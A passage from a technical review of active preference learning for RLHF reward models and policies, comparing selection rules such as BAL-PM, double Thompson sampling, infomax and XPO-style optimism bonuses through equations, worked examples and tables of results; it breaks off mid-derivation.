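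Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), adds a term to the BALD score that favours prompts unlike those already chosen:

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\lambda\Big(\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big)$$

To compute the new term, a language model turns each prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts lie close together. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool, with $k=13$ in the experiments, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts that are at least as close to $x$ as that neighbour. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, $d$ is a tuning constant, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. The expression in brackets estimates how much choosing $x$ would add to the entropy of the chosen prompts, a measure of how widely they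 are spread.

With the published settings, $\lambda=0.01$ and $d=1$, the first chosen neighbour lowers a pair's score by 0.01, the second by another 0.005 and the third by about 0.003. An ensemble split evenly between predictions of 40% and 60% has a BALD score of 0.02, so one neighbour cancels half of that pair's advantage. The program updates $n(x)$ after every pick, so once one comparison for a post enters the batch, the others for that post drop down the ranking. $U$ stays the same until the batch has been labelled and the ensemble retrained. Nearly all BAL-PM batches contained 320 different posts until the pool began to run out of new ones.

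Melo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, acquiring up to 24,000 labels in batches of 320. After each batch, they measured how well the ensemble predicted human choices on new comparisons, using log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

- On 50,719 held-out Reddit comparisons, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection, a label-efficiency ratio of 1.5. BALD alone was no better than random.
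- On summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training pool, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels, a ratio of about 3. BALD alone also beat random selection here, by less.
- With frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the saving on the Reddit data was still 31–33%.

With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also predicted about as well as a model trained on all 92,858. Much of this nearly fourfold reduction in labels comes from redundancy in the pool. If random selection still needs 1.5 times as many labels as BAL-PM at that level of accuracy, about 36,000 random labels would also match the full dataset.

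Performance fell when Melo and colleagues removed either the uncertainty term or the entropy term from the score, and when they replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty about the label. Annotators agree on only about 60–75% of comparisons in datasets like these, so a rule that selects pairs for any kind of uncertainty will pick many on which people disagree. Adding the entropy term to two other measures of uncertainty improved both, which suggests that the lack of variety was a general problem, not one specific to BALD.

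The experiment used 33,083 additional labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training and to tune the settings, more than the 24,000 labels the selection rules could request. Every rule used the same additional labels, so the comparison with random selection may still be fair, but a team starting without labels couldn't reproduce the whole procedure with only 24,000.

Melo and colleagues also tested BAL-PM on a preference model's predictions, and didn't use that model to train a language model. They argue that better predictions should lead to better policies, and support this with a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are single numbers. In the simulation, policies improved as predictions did.

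### Wide uncertainty and doubt about the winner

A preference model can be sure which of two responses is better but very unsure how much better it is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses this distinction to choose which pairs to label, with the goal of predicting the right winner for every pair in the pool from as few labels as possible.

Suppose the current reward model estimates the score difference between two responses and gives a confidence interval around it. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues' 2024 method, active preference optimization, labels the pair with the widest interval. Uncertainty sampling, an older rule, labels the pair whose estimated difference is closest to zero. The 2026 paper's greedy rule combines the two by labelling the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty":

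$$\text{half-width of the interval}-|\text{estimated score difference}|$$

This is how much the interval must shrink to exclude zero. A negative value means the winner is already clear. An invented example shows how the three rules differ.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

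Active preference optimization picks pair 1, even though that pair's interval runs from 1 to 5 and the first response almost certainly wins. Uncertainty sampling picks pair 3, for which the model's estimate is already fairly precise. The greedy rule picks pair 2.

In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than the rule that labels the pair with the widest interval. The paper considers $d$ unrelated comparisons, one of which is nearly a tie, with a true score difference of $\varepsilon$. The widest-interval rule labels all pairs almost equally often until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule drops each pair once its winner is clear and takes on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these expressions give 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. The advantage should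 be smaller for real comparisons, which share many features, because a label on one pair also narrows the intervals of others.

The paper tests the greedy rule on human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and labels arrive in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices was higher with the greedy rule than with random selection, active preference optimization or three other rules. One of these, D-optimal design, picks the pairs that most reduce overall uncertainty about the model's parameters, which tends to spread the labels out. It did well early and then levelled off. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy rule by the end.

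This pattern fits the BAL-PM results, where the entropy term also had the most influence at the start and its share of the score fell as labels accumulated. Variety seems to matter most when there are few labels, and uncertainty about particular pairs seems to matter more later. In a synthetic test in the 2026 paper, 40 of the 100 comparisons were close and nearly identical to one another. Uncertainty sampling, which ignores variety, used most of its labels on those 40 and did much worse than random selection.

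The paper also tests whether the reward models are useful for choosing responses. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight responses, the trained reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the pick. The greedy rule scored higher on average than all five alternatives, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero. This test is closer to practical use than measuring prediction accuracy, though the language model never learns from the labels.

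Ji, He and Gu's 2024 active-query method also selects close comparisons. As Melo and colleagues summarize it, the method makes an optimistic estimate of the score gap between responses, picks the responses with the smallest gap, and uses an uncertainty estimate to reduce the number of queries.

### From the reward model to the policy

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, evaluated the final policy instead. Their main method has the policy write new responses, but they also developed a version for existing datasets, AE-DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It uses the DPO identity to compute a score for each response from the policy. To estimate the policy's uncertainty, it uses dropout, switching off random parts of the network on each pass and measuring how much the results vary.

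Each prompt then gets the value

$$\alpha(x)=\max_{y}\overline r(x,y)-\max_{y}\underline r(x,y)$$

where $\overline r$ and $\underline r$ are the upper and lower ends of the plausible range for a response's score, and the maximum is over the responses available for that prompt. Suppose one response plausibly scores between 1 and 2 and the other between −3 and 0. The value is $2-1=1$. The second response has the wider range, but it doesn't count because that response can't be the best. BALD, like infomax, has no such safeguard.

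Mehta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 comparisons chosen by AE-DPO, by random selection, or by a simpler rule based on the variance of the policy's log-probabilities. They used Anthropic's dataset and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of Reddit comments. GPT-3.5 compared the policy's responses with the preferred ones in each dataset. AE-DPO had the highest win rates late in training, but they call the results noisy and could run only a few repetitions. They do not report how many labels, if any, AE-DPO saved.

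In a third dataset, based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, correct answers earned the highest reward, abstaining earned less, and wrong answers earned the least. Only AE-DPO trained the model to abstain more often when its answer would have been wrong, and the effect was modest. Overall, this is weak evidence that choosing comparisons from a fixed pool improves the policy.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) also trains the policy directly on the chosen pairs, but its pool is fixed only within a round. At the start of each round, the latest policy generates several new pairs of responses for every prompt. ActiveDPO then selects a batch of these pairs, has annotators label them, and runs DPO. Comparing it with ordinary offline DPO would therefore measure the benefit of fresh responses together with the benefit of choosing which pairs to label.

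### Pairing responses from many models

The datasets above contain ready-made comparisons. In a pool with many responses to each prompt, the selection rule also chooses which two to pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses such a pool, with responses from 30 open-weight language models in 12 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Thirty responses to a prompt make 435 possible pairs, and the selection rule picks one. A large language model acts as the oracle, rating both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average rating is labeled as preferred. An ensemble of reward models learns from the labels as they come in and guides later choices.

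Melikidze and colleagues compared several familiar rules with new ones designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward models from the ensemble and pairs the first model's highest-ranked response with the second's lowest-ranked. In the earlier example with four candidates, it would most often compare A and D, the best and worst on average. DeltaUCB calculates each win probability using the top of one response's plausible range and the bottom of the other's, then picks the pair with the highest.

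Two other methods produce wide gaps without using an uncertainty estimate. MaxMin has the oracle rate all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen needs no labels because it always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

Melikidze and colleagues used each resulting dataset to train a policy by DPO and, separately, a new reward model, both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the improvement over that starting model. The policy column averages results on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the last column shows results on a benchmark for reward models.

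| Selection rule | Responses rated per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. Infomax and double Thompson sampling both produced worse policies than random pairs did, by more than the noise threshold. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, but it often paired two strong ones, and the policy learned little from the contrast between them.

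The rules designed to find wide gaps did far better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones, so the label-efficiency ratio is at least 6 at random selection's final performance. The chat benchmark accounts for a large part of the average gain. Without it, double reversed Thompson sampling still improves the policy by 0.083 on average, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

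But this saving has little to do with epistemic uncertainty. MaxMin and DeltaQwen don't use it and produce policies about as good. When a pair has a very wide gap, the ensemble can usually predict the winner, so the label provides little information. The policy benefits from training on the pair whether or not it needed a label. The ensemble helps by finding such pairs with only two ratings per prompt, where MaxMin needs 30.

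DeltaQwen needs no labels, but its reward model was much worse than one trained on random pairs, and its policies lost much of their advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or with SimPO, a related loss that adjusts for response length. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, though only with large datasets. The poor results of double Thompson sampling in the table are therefore partly due to DPO.

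For reward models, the savings were smaller. Active selection needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full set of roughly 60,000, a ratio of about 1.5. BAL-PM had the same ratio on the Reddit summaries, with human labels and a different measure. Infomax was slightly ahead of random selection here, but the difference was within the noise.

The advice to pair responses of very different quality differs from the advice in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* to label close comparisons because the two have different aims. Close comparisons are the most informative for a reward model that must identify every winner correctly. Confusing two responses of nearly equal quality does little harm to a policy, and DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. The quality gaps in this pool are also unusually wide because its responses come from models of very different sizes.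 Candidates sampled from a single policy are likely to be much closer in quality, so there would be fewer wide gaps to select.

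## Double Thompson sampling with a fixed language model

In a February 2024 experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues drew all the candidate responses from Gemini Nano, a small model in Google's Gemini family. Gemini Nano writes new responses throughout the run, but its parameters stay fixed, so the responses don't improve. Only a small reward model learns, and the experiment measures how many labels it needs before it can reliably pick good responses from Gemini Nano's output.

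Each round starts with 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to each prompt, the selection rule picks two of them, and a simulator returns one label per prompt. The program adds the 32 labels to a buffer that holds the latest 3,200, trains the reward model on random batches from the buffer, and uses the updated model to choose the next round's pairs.

The simulator is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices. It correctly predicts about 75% of held-out choices. For each pair, it converts its two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and draws the label at random with that probability. Two labels drawn for the same pair agree only 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the higher-scoring response won three times in four. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare this random labeling to sending each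 question to a different rater from a large pool.

To answer a new prompt, the final policy has Gemini Nano write 100 responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This avoids the computation and delicate tuning that reinforcement learning requires. The number of samples, like $\beta$ in the KL-regularized objective, affects how close the output stays to the original model, and fewer samples keep it closer. The win rate is the simulator's average probability, over 2,048 held-out prompts, of preferring the chosen response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

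Best-of-100 selection also limits how much preference labels can improve the answers. If Gemini Nano writes a kind of excellent answer once in 10,000 samples, one will be among the 100 candidates only about 1% of the time, however good the reward model becomes.

### How the ensemble's members stay different

The reward model takes as input Gemini Nano's last-layer embedding, a vector that represents the prompt and response together. It passes the vector through two hidden layers of 128 units each and outputs a score. Passive sampling and Boltzmann exploration use one such network, while infomax and double Thompson sampling use an ensemble of ten.

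All ten networks learn from the same labels, so they could end up agreeing even about responses on which the labels provide no evidence. The training loss prevents this by penalizing each network for moving away from its own random starting weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_2-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{z=1}^{10}\;\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w\mid z)-r_\theta(x,y_l\mid z)\big)$$

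Here $\theta$ contains the weights of all ten networks, $\tilde\theta$ contains their starting values, and $r_\theta(x,y\mid z)$ is the score from network $z$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the networks.

In an invented example, a response's score depends on its accuracy and its humour, but every labelled pair so far has differed only in accuracy. The labels then determine the weight on accuracy but not the weight on humour. An ordinary penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, would give humour a weight of zero in all ten networks, even though no label shows that humour doesn't matter. With the penalty above, each network keeps its random starting weight for humour, perhaps 0.8 in one and −0.5 in another. The networks therefore disagree about funny responses, which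 makes the selection rule more likely to choose one for labelling. Labels on pairs that differ in humour then bring the ten weights closer together.

The penalty has to weaken as labels accumulate, or the networks would keep disagreeing even where there are enough labels to determine the answer. Dwaracherla and colleagues make $\lambda$ inversely proportional to the number of labels collected, so after 3,200 labels it is a hundredth of what it was after 32. They also varied the ensemble size and found little improvement beyond ten networks.

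Later work has kept the basic design. Melikidze and colleagues use 20 networks with the same kind of penalty and add a term that keeps each network's scores centred near zero. Adding a constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so without this term the networks could drift apart by constants, which would inflate an uncertainty measure based on the spread of raw scores. Asghari and colleagues instead pair each trained network with a fixed random network and add the two outputs.

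### Results of the four rules

Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned each method separately, including its learning rate and the number of training steps per round. For Boltzmann exploration they tried eight temperatures between 0 and 1,000. Low temperatures worked best, and very high ones gave about the same results as passive sampling, as expected. A variant that always included the top-scoring response and drew only the second at random did no better. They conclude that Boltzmann exploration is probably about as good as a selection rule can be without an estimate of uncertainty.

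On average over five random seeds, active exploration learned faster than passive sampling and reached higher win rates, and double Thompson sampling performed best of the four methods. With roughly 3,000 labels, it matched the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. This took fewer than 100 rounds instead of more than 900.

Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect this happened because infomax seeks information regardless of response quality.

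This is plausible because the two rules choose from very different numbers of pairs. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and infomax can choose any of them. Double Thompson sampling normally chooses only among responses that at least one of the ten networks ranks first, which leaves at most ten responses and 45 pairs. Early in training, a label on almost any disputed pair can improve the network weights that affect every score. Later, the reward model already separates good responses from bad ones and only its top choice affects the win rate, so a label that settles the order of the 60th and 80th best responses helps little.

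Melikidze and colleagues later measured the quality of the responses each rule selected, using an AI judge's ratings from 1 to 5. The average was 3.4 for infomax, 4.0 for random pairs and 4.7 for double Thompson sampling. In their pool of responses from 30 models, infomax tended to select responses from small, older models, which occasionally wrote good responses but often failed. This pattern fits the explanation, though the responses in this pool vary much more than those from Gemini Nano alone.

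All the learning curves in the 2024 experiment appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward models, but the small buffer may also contribute. By the time passive sampling has used 30,000 labels, its reward model can train on only the latest 3,200, while double Thompson sampling at 3,000 labels can still train on all of them. The buffer can't explain the whole advantage, because double Thompson sampling also did better with the same number of labels. But a passive learner that could reuse all its labels might have needed fewer than 30,000 to reach the same win rate, which would make the tenfold difference smaller.

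Dwaracherla and colleagues also see signs that the saving grows with the amount of feedback, though they call their plots inconclusive. They speculate that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. But label-efficiency ratios tend to grow anyway as curves level off, so this experiment gives little support for that extrapolation.

### Testing the uncertainty estimates

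An ensemble's disagreement is useful only if it reflects what the reward model has yet to learn. Scoring predictions one at a time, the usual test, can't show whether it does. Suppose a single network gives response A a 50% chance of beating response B, while one member of a two-member ensemble gives it 90% and the other 10%. The ensemble's average is also 50%, so the network and the ensemble get the same score on any one label.

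The single network and the ensemble make different predictions about several labels for the same pair. Under the single network, the labels are independent, like separate coin tosses. Under the ensemble, the first label is evidence about which member is right, so it changes the probabilities of the later labels. The table gives each model's probability for two sequences of five labels.

| Labels on the same pair | Single network | Two-member ensemble |
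|---|---|---|
| A wins all five | 0.031 | 0.295 |
| A wins the first three, B the last two | 0.031 | 0.004 |

If A is much better, the first sequence is likely and the ensemble scores far better. If the two responses are equally good and the labels are noisy, mixed sequences are common and the ensemble scores worse. A model therefore does better on a test of joint predictions if it distinguishes uncertainty about which response is better from randomness in the labels.

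This test would need very large batches if comparisons were chosen at random, because most comparisons have little relation to one another. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead use a shortcut called dyadic sampling. They choose two comparisons at random, build a batch by drawing repeatedly from those two, and compute the loss on the whole batch, then average the loss over many such batches.

After training on 40,000 labels, the single network and the ensemble had similar losses on individual predictions, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower. The similar individual losses make it less likely that double Thompson sampling beat Boltzmann exploration simply because its reward model predicted individual choices better. Widening the single network to as many as 2,048 hidden units per layer brought no substantial improvement.

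The joint test is fairly easy to pass, because a single network cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues call it a sanity check. They also used the joint loss to choose learning rates, so the test wasn't an entirely independent check on the finished models. The comparison shows that the ensemble's disagreement contains real information, but not how accurately that disagreement measures the remaining uncertainty.

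### Recovering from a wrong prediction

To illustrate how uncertainty helps, Dwaracherla and colleagues followed the predictions for one prompt during training. With a probability of 57.5%, the simulator preferred the response that double Thompson sampling eventually chose to the one that Boltzmann exploration chose.

At some points in training, both reward models gave the better response less than a 50% chance of winning. The ensemble's confidence interval, which extended two standard deviations on each side of its prediction, still reached above 50%, so the better response remained a plausible winner. By 40,000 labels, the ensemble's prediction had risen above 50%, while the Boltzmann reward model's prediction was still below it.

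Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature can get stuck in this way because it mostly compares the responses that already score highest. It seldom selects a good response whose score is too low, so it seldom gets a label that would correct that score. Double Thompson sampling keeps selecting a response as long as some network ranks it first.

This prompt illustrates the mechanism only indirectly, because it came from the evaluation set and neither method could request labels for it. The ensemble must have corrected its prediction by training on labels for other prompts. The two responses are also nearly tied, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A single prompt can't show how often such corrections happen or how much of the higher win rate they explain.

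### What the tenfold saving measures

Gemini Nano never changes, so the saving can't come from the language model writing better candidates as training proceeds. The ratio therefore excludes any effect of online training, and it measures exploration more cleanly than a comparison with offline training would.

The active and passive arms differ in which responses they label, as well as in whether they use uncertainty. The final policy always picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, so the reward model has to be accurate about responses that score unusually well. Passive sampling mostly labels ordinary responses, while Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling concentrate on high-scoring ones, which are closer to what the final policy will produce. This closer match, rather than the use of uncertainty estimates, may explain part of their advantage over passive sampling.

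Comparing double Thompson sampling with Boltzmann exploration therefore gives better evidence that uncertainty helps, since both concentrate on high-scoring responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe the gap between them as large. They did not test passive sampling with the ensemble as its reward model, which would have been a useful control. The similar losses on individual predictions suggest that the ensemble alone would not have helped much, but those losses don't directly measure how well a model picks the best of 100 responses.

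The result also depends on the simulator, which supplies the labels and, in place of human raters, compares the final responses. A reward model that learns the simulator's mistakes can therefore produce a higher win rate. The same simulator evaluates all four methods, so this doesn't necessarily favour any of them, but a method that is better at finding responses the simulator scores highly may also be better at finding ones it scores too highly.

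Finally, the experiment measures how much preference data a reward model needs for best-of-100 selection, which requires generating 100 responses for every answer. A developer would usually train the language model against the reward model instead, and the trained model could then write responses unlike any the reward model had seen. Dwaracherla and colleagues expect exploration to keep its advantages when more of the language model is trained, but they left that to future work. Liu and colleagues later applied Thompson sampling to a policy that learns. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues also trained the language model, but they used an infomax-type rule and did not compare it with double Thompson sampling.

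### Later tests of the same idea

Melikidze and colleagues ran the closest later test of the reward-model result in 2026. They also put an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, and they took most of the ensemble's settings from the 2024 work. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs on their original set of prompts, and they repeated the comparison on three other sets. The table shows how much each resulting dataset improved a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

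| Prompts | Random pairs | Infomax | Double Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (80,000) | +0.223 | +0.244 | +0.219 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork (140,000) | +0.269 | +0.300 | +0.247 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | +0.360 | +0.306 | +0.243 |

Double Thompson sampling came last on all three sets, although on Skywork the gap between it and random pairs was well within the noise. Infomax did slightly better than random pairs on two sets and clearly worse on the third. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned the ensemble's settings for reward modelling under each active rule.

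The two experiments differ in important ways, so this isn't a failed replication. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether a reward model could pick the best response from the same source that supplied its training pairs. Melikidze and colleagues used the selected pairs to train a separate reward model, then tested it on a broad range of tasks. Double Thompson sampling's pairs were too similar in quality for that purpose. The preferred responses averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the rejected ones 4.58, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 for random pairs. The ensemble was also built on a model already trained to score responses, so it could probably identify strong candidates from the start.

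The two studies use slightly different selection rules. In the 2024 version, one randomly drawn network scores all the candidates, so the scores of similar responses are correlated. Melikidze and colleagues instead draw each response's score independently from its plausible range, so two responses that say nearly the same thing can get quite different scores. Independent draws discard the correlations between predictions that joint-likelihood tests measure, but neither study tests how much this affects which pairs are chosen.

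In both experiments, the small networks started from random weights, but developers often have old preference data that they could use to train the networks beforehand. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) studied this idea in a much simpler setting. Its method, a form of Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling), first uses a fixed set of comparisons to estimate which options are likely to be good, then improves the estimate by trying options and observing numerical rewards.

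The method also models the reliability of the rater who made the old comparisons. One parameter describes how well the rater knows the true rewards, and another describes how consistently they choose the option they believe is better. Comparisons from an unreliable rater have less influence on the starting estimate. To approximate a random draw from the plausible reward functions, the practical version adds noise to the observed rewards, randomly leaves out about half of the old comparisons, and refits the model.

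In simulations with 10 options and 100 rounds, averaged over five runs, as few as five old comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced regret by 25–50%. The method still beat its competitors when Agnihotri and colleagues gave it wrong values for the rater's reliability. These results make it plausible that old preference data would help an ensemble explore, but the simulations involved no language model, and the online feedback consisted of numerical scores, which carry more information than comparisons. Such data would probably also help passive sampling, so it could either increase or reduce the tenfold saving.

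## Optimism bonuses added to the training loss

Every selection rule described so far picks among responses that a model has already written, so it can't help when the best answers almost never appear among them. An optimism bonus acts earlier, as an extra term in the training loss that changes the policy's parameters so that it writes different responses in the next round. The program can then label random pairs of these responses. The method needs no ensemble of reward models and no extra candidates.

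Three groups proposed such bonuses for DPO almost simultaneously in May 2024. Their methods are XPO, SELM and VPO.

### One gradient step of XPO

XPO (exploratory preference optimization) is the method of Xie and colleagues, whose bonus term appeared earlier. After $t$ labelled pairs, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\pi)=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

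The first sum is the bonus, with strength $\alpha$. It lowers the probability of the reference model's response in each pair, $\tilde y_i$, whether that response was preferred or rejected. The second sum is the DPO loss over all pairs labelled so far.

In an invented example, a prompt has only three possible responses, and the policy still equals the reference model. The policy stores one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The policy generated A, the reference model generated B, and the oracle preferred B. One training step with $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and a step size of 1 changes the logits as follows.

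| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Change from the DPO loss | −0.050 | +0.050 | 0 |
| Change from the bonus | +0.005 | −0.006 | +0.001 |
| Total change | −0.045 | +0.044 | +0.001 |

The DPO loss moves only the two responses in the pair. The bonus lowers B and raises every other response in proportion to its current probability. C, which nobody has compared with anything, rises slightly, but A, which was already common, rises far more.

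When the reference model writes A or C instead, the bonus lowers that response's logit. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the bonus changes each logit by $\alpha\,(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, which is zero while the policy equals the reference model. Suppose later labels raise C's probability from 0.10 to 0.15 and cut B's from 0.40 to 0.25. The bonus then raises C's logit by 0.0005 on average and lowers B's by 0.0015.

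In this simple setting, the bonus amplifies departures from the reference model that the labels have already started. It does not measure which responses are uncertain. In a real language model, all responses share parameters, so pushing the model away from familiar text can also raise the probability of unsampled responses. The DPO loss limits this drift because it rises when the policy's implicit scores stop matching the labels.

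### XPO against the same training without the bonus

To test XPO, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each. An 8-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels. The baseline was iterative DPO, the same procedure with $\alpha=0$. The table shows results on two chat benchmarks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

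| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher on AlpacaEval, 2.3 higher on Arena-Hard and 3.0 higher on GSM8K. But Xie and colleagues warn that scores on the chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds. A lead of about 2 points in a single run could therefore be chance.

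The number of rounds also matters. In the theory, the policy updates after every labelled pair. Xie and colleagues say that their guarantee still holds with fewer, larger rounds, but three rounds leave little opportunity for the bonus to affect exploration. In each of the first two rounds, the bonus affects the responses sampled in the next round. In the third, it affects only the final policy, because labelling has ended.

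Both policies trained on responses from the same starting model in round 1, so their scores after that round show the effect of the bonus without any exploration. XPO was slightly behind on all three tests then and took the lead later. We would expect this pattern if the bonus led to more useful responses, but the differences are too small to confirm it. Liu and colleagues later ran XPO fully online to compare it with their own Thompson sampling method.

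Xie and colleagues also compare XPO with a public model that trained on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, and so used four times as many responses as XPO. XPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1) and lower on AlpacaEval (29.4 against 31.7). But DPO without the bonus also beat the public model on Arena-Hard with as few responses as XPO, so most of the fourfold reduction in responses can't come from the bonus.

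### How SELM and VPO differ

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, reach nearly the same loss by starting from an optimistic reward model:

$$\max_{r}\Big[\alpha\max_{y}r(x,y)-\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D})\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D})$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled pairs. Between two reward models that fit the labels equally well, this objective favours the one that gives some response a very high score. The policy then generates that response for the oracle to judge.

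To turn this into a loss for the policy, they measure each score relative to the score of a response from the reference model, add a KL penalty, and use the DPO identity to replace the scores with probabilities. The result is the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$, which has the same form as XPO.

In practice the two methods push the policy away from different text. XPO keeps the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference throughout, while SELM replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round, so SELM's bonus discourages the kind of text the policy has recently generated. Their training pairs also differ. In SELM, the current model generates one new response to each prompt, the oracle ranks it together with two existing responses from a public dataset, and training uses the best and the worst of the three. Some pairs may therefore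 contain no new response.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also want to correct a side effect of DPO, which lowers the probability of the reference model's responses and so favours unseen text indiscriminately. They show that the gradient of their bonus weights each response the policy writes by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. The weight is 2 if training has halved a response's probability and one half if training has doubled it. The bonus therefore penalises most heavily the responses that the policy already scores poorly.

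Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained two models with SELM, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for three rounds with labels from PairRM, a small ranking model. AlpacaEval win rates rose by 16.2 and 11.8 points over the starting models, respectively. These gains include everything that ordinary iterative DPO would have achieved. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO without a bonus gained 18 points over its starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that SELM won direct comparisons with iterative DPO.

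Cen, Mei and colleagues proposed the third method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes VPO as lowering the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over a "calibration" distribution of responses, which VPO assumes have an average reward of zero. The assumption is useful because comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so without some anchor an optimistic reward model could raise every score.

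Nobody can sample from this idealized distribution, so VPO uses the losing responses in the labelled pairs instead. In the three-response example, VPO would have lowered the probability of A, which lost, whereas XPO lowered the probability of B. Xie and colleagues note that Cen and colleagues also found benefits from exploration in their experiments.

### A bonus that cancels out

In October 2025, Li and colleagues argued that the theory behind these bonuses is flawed. They consider a bonus equal to the best KL-regularized reward that any policy could attain under the reward model $r$:

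$$B(r)=\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

The derivation takes three steps:

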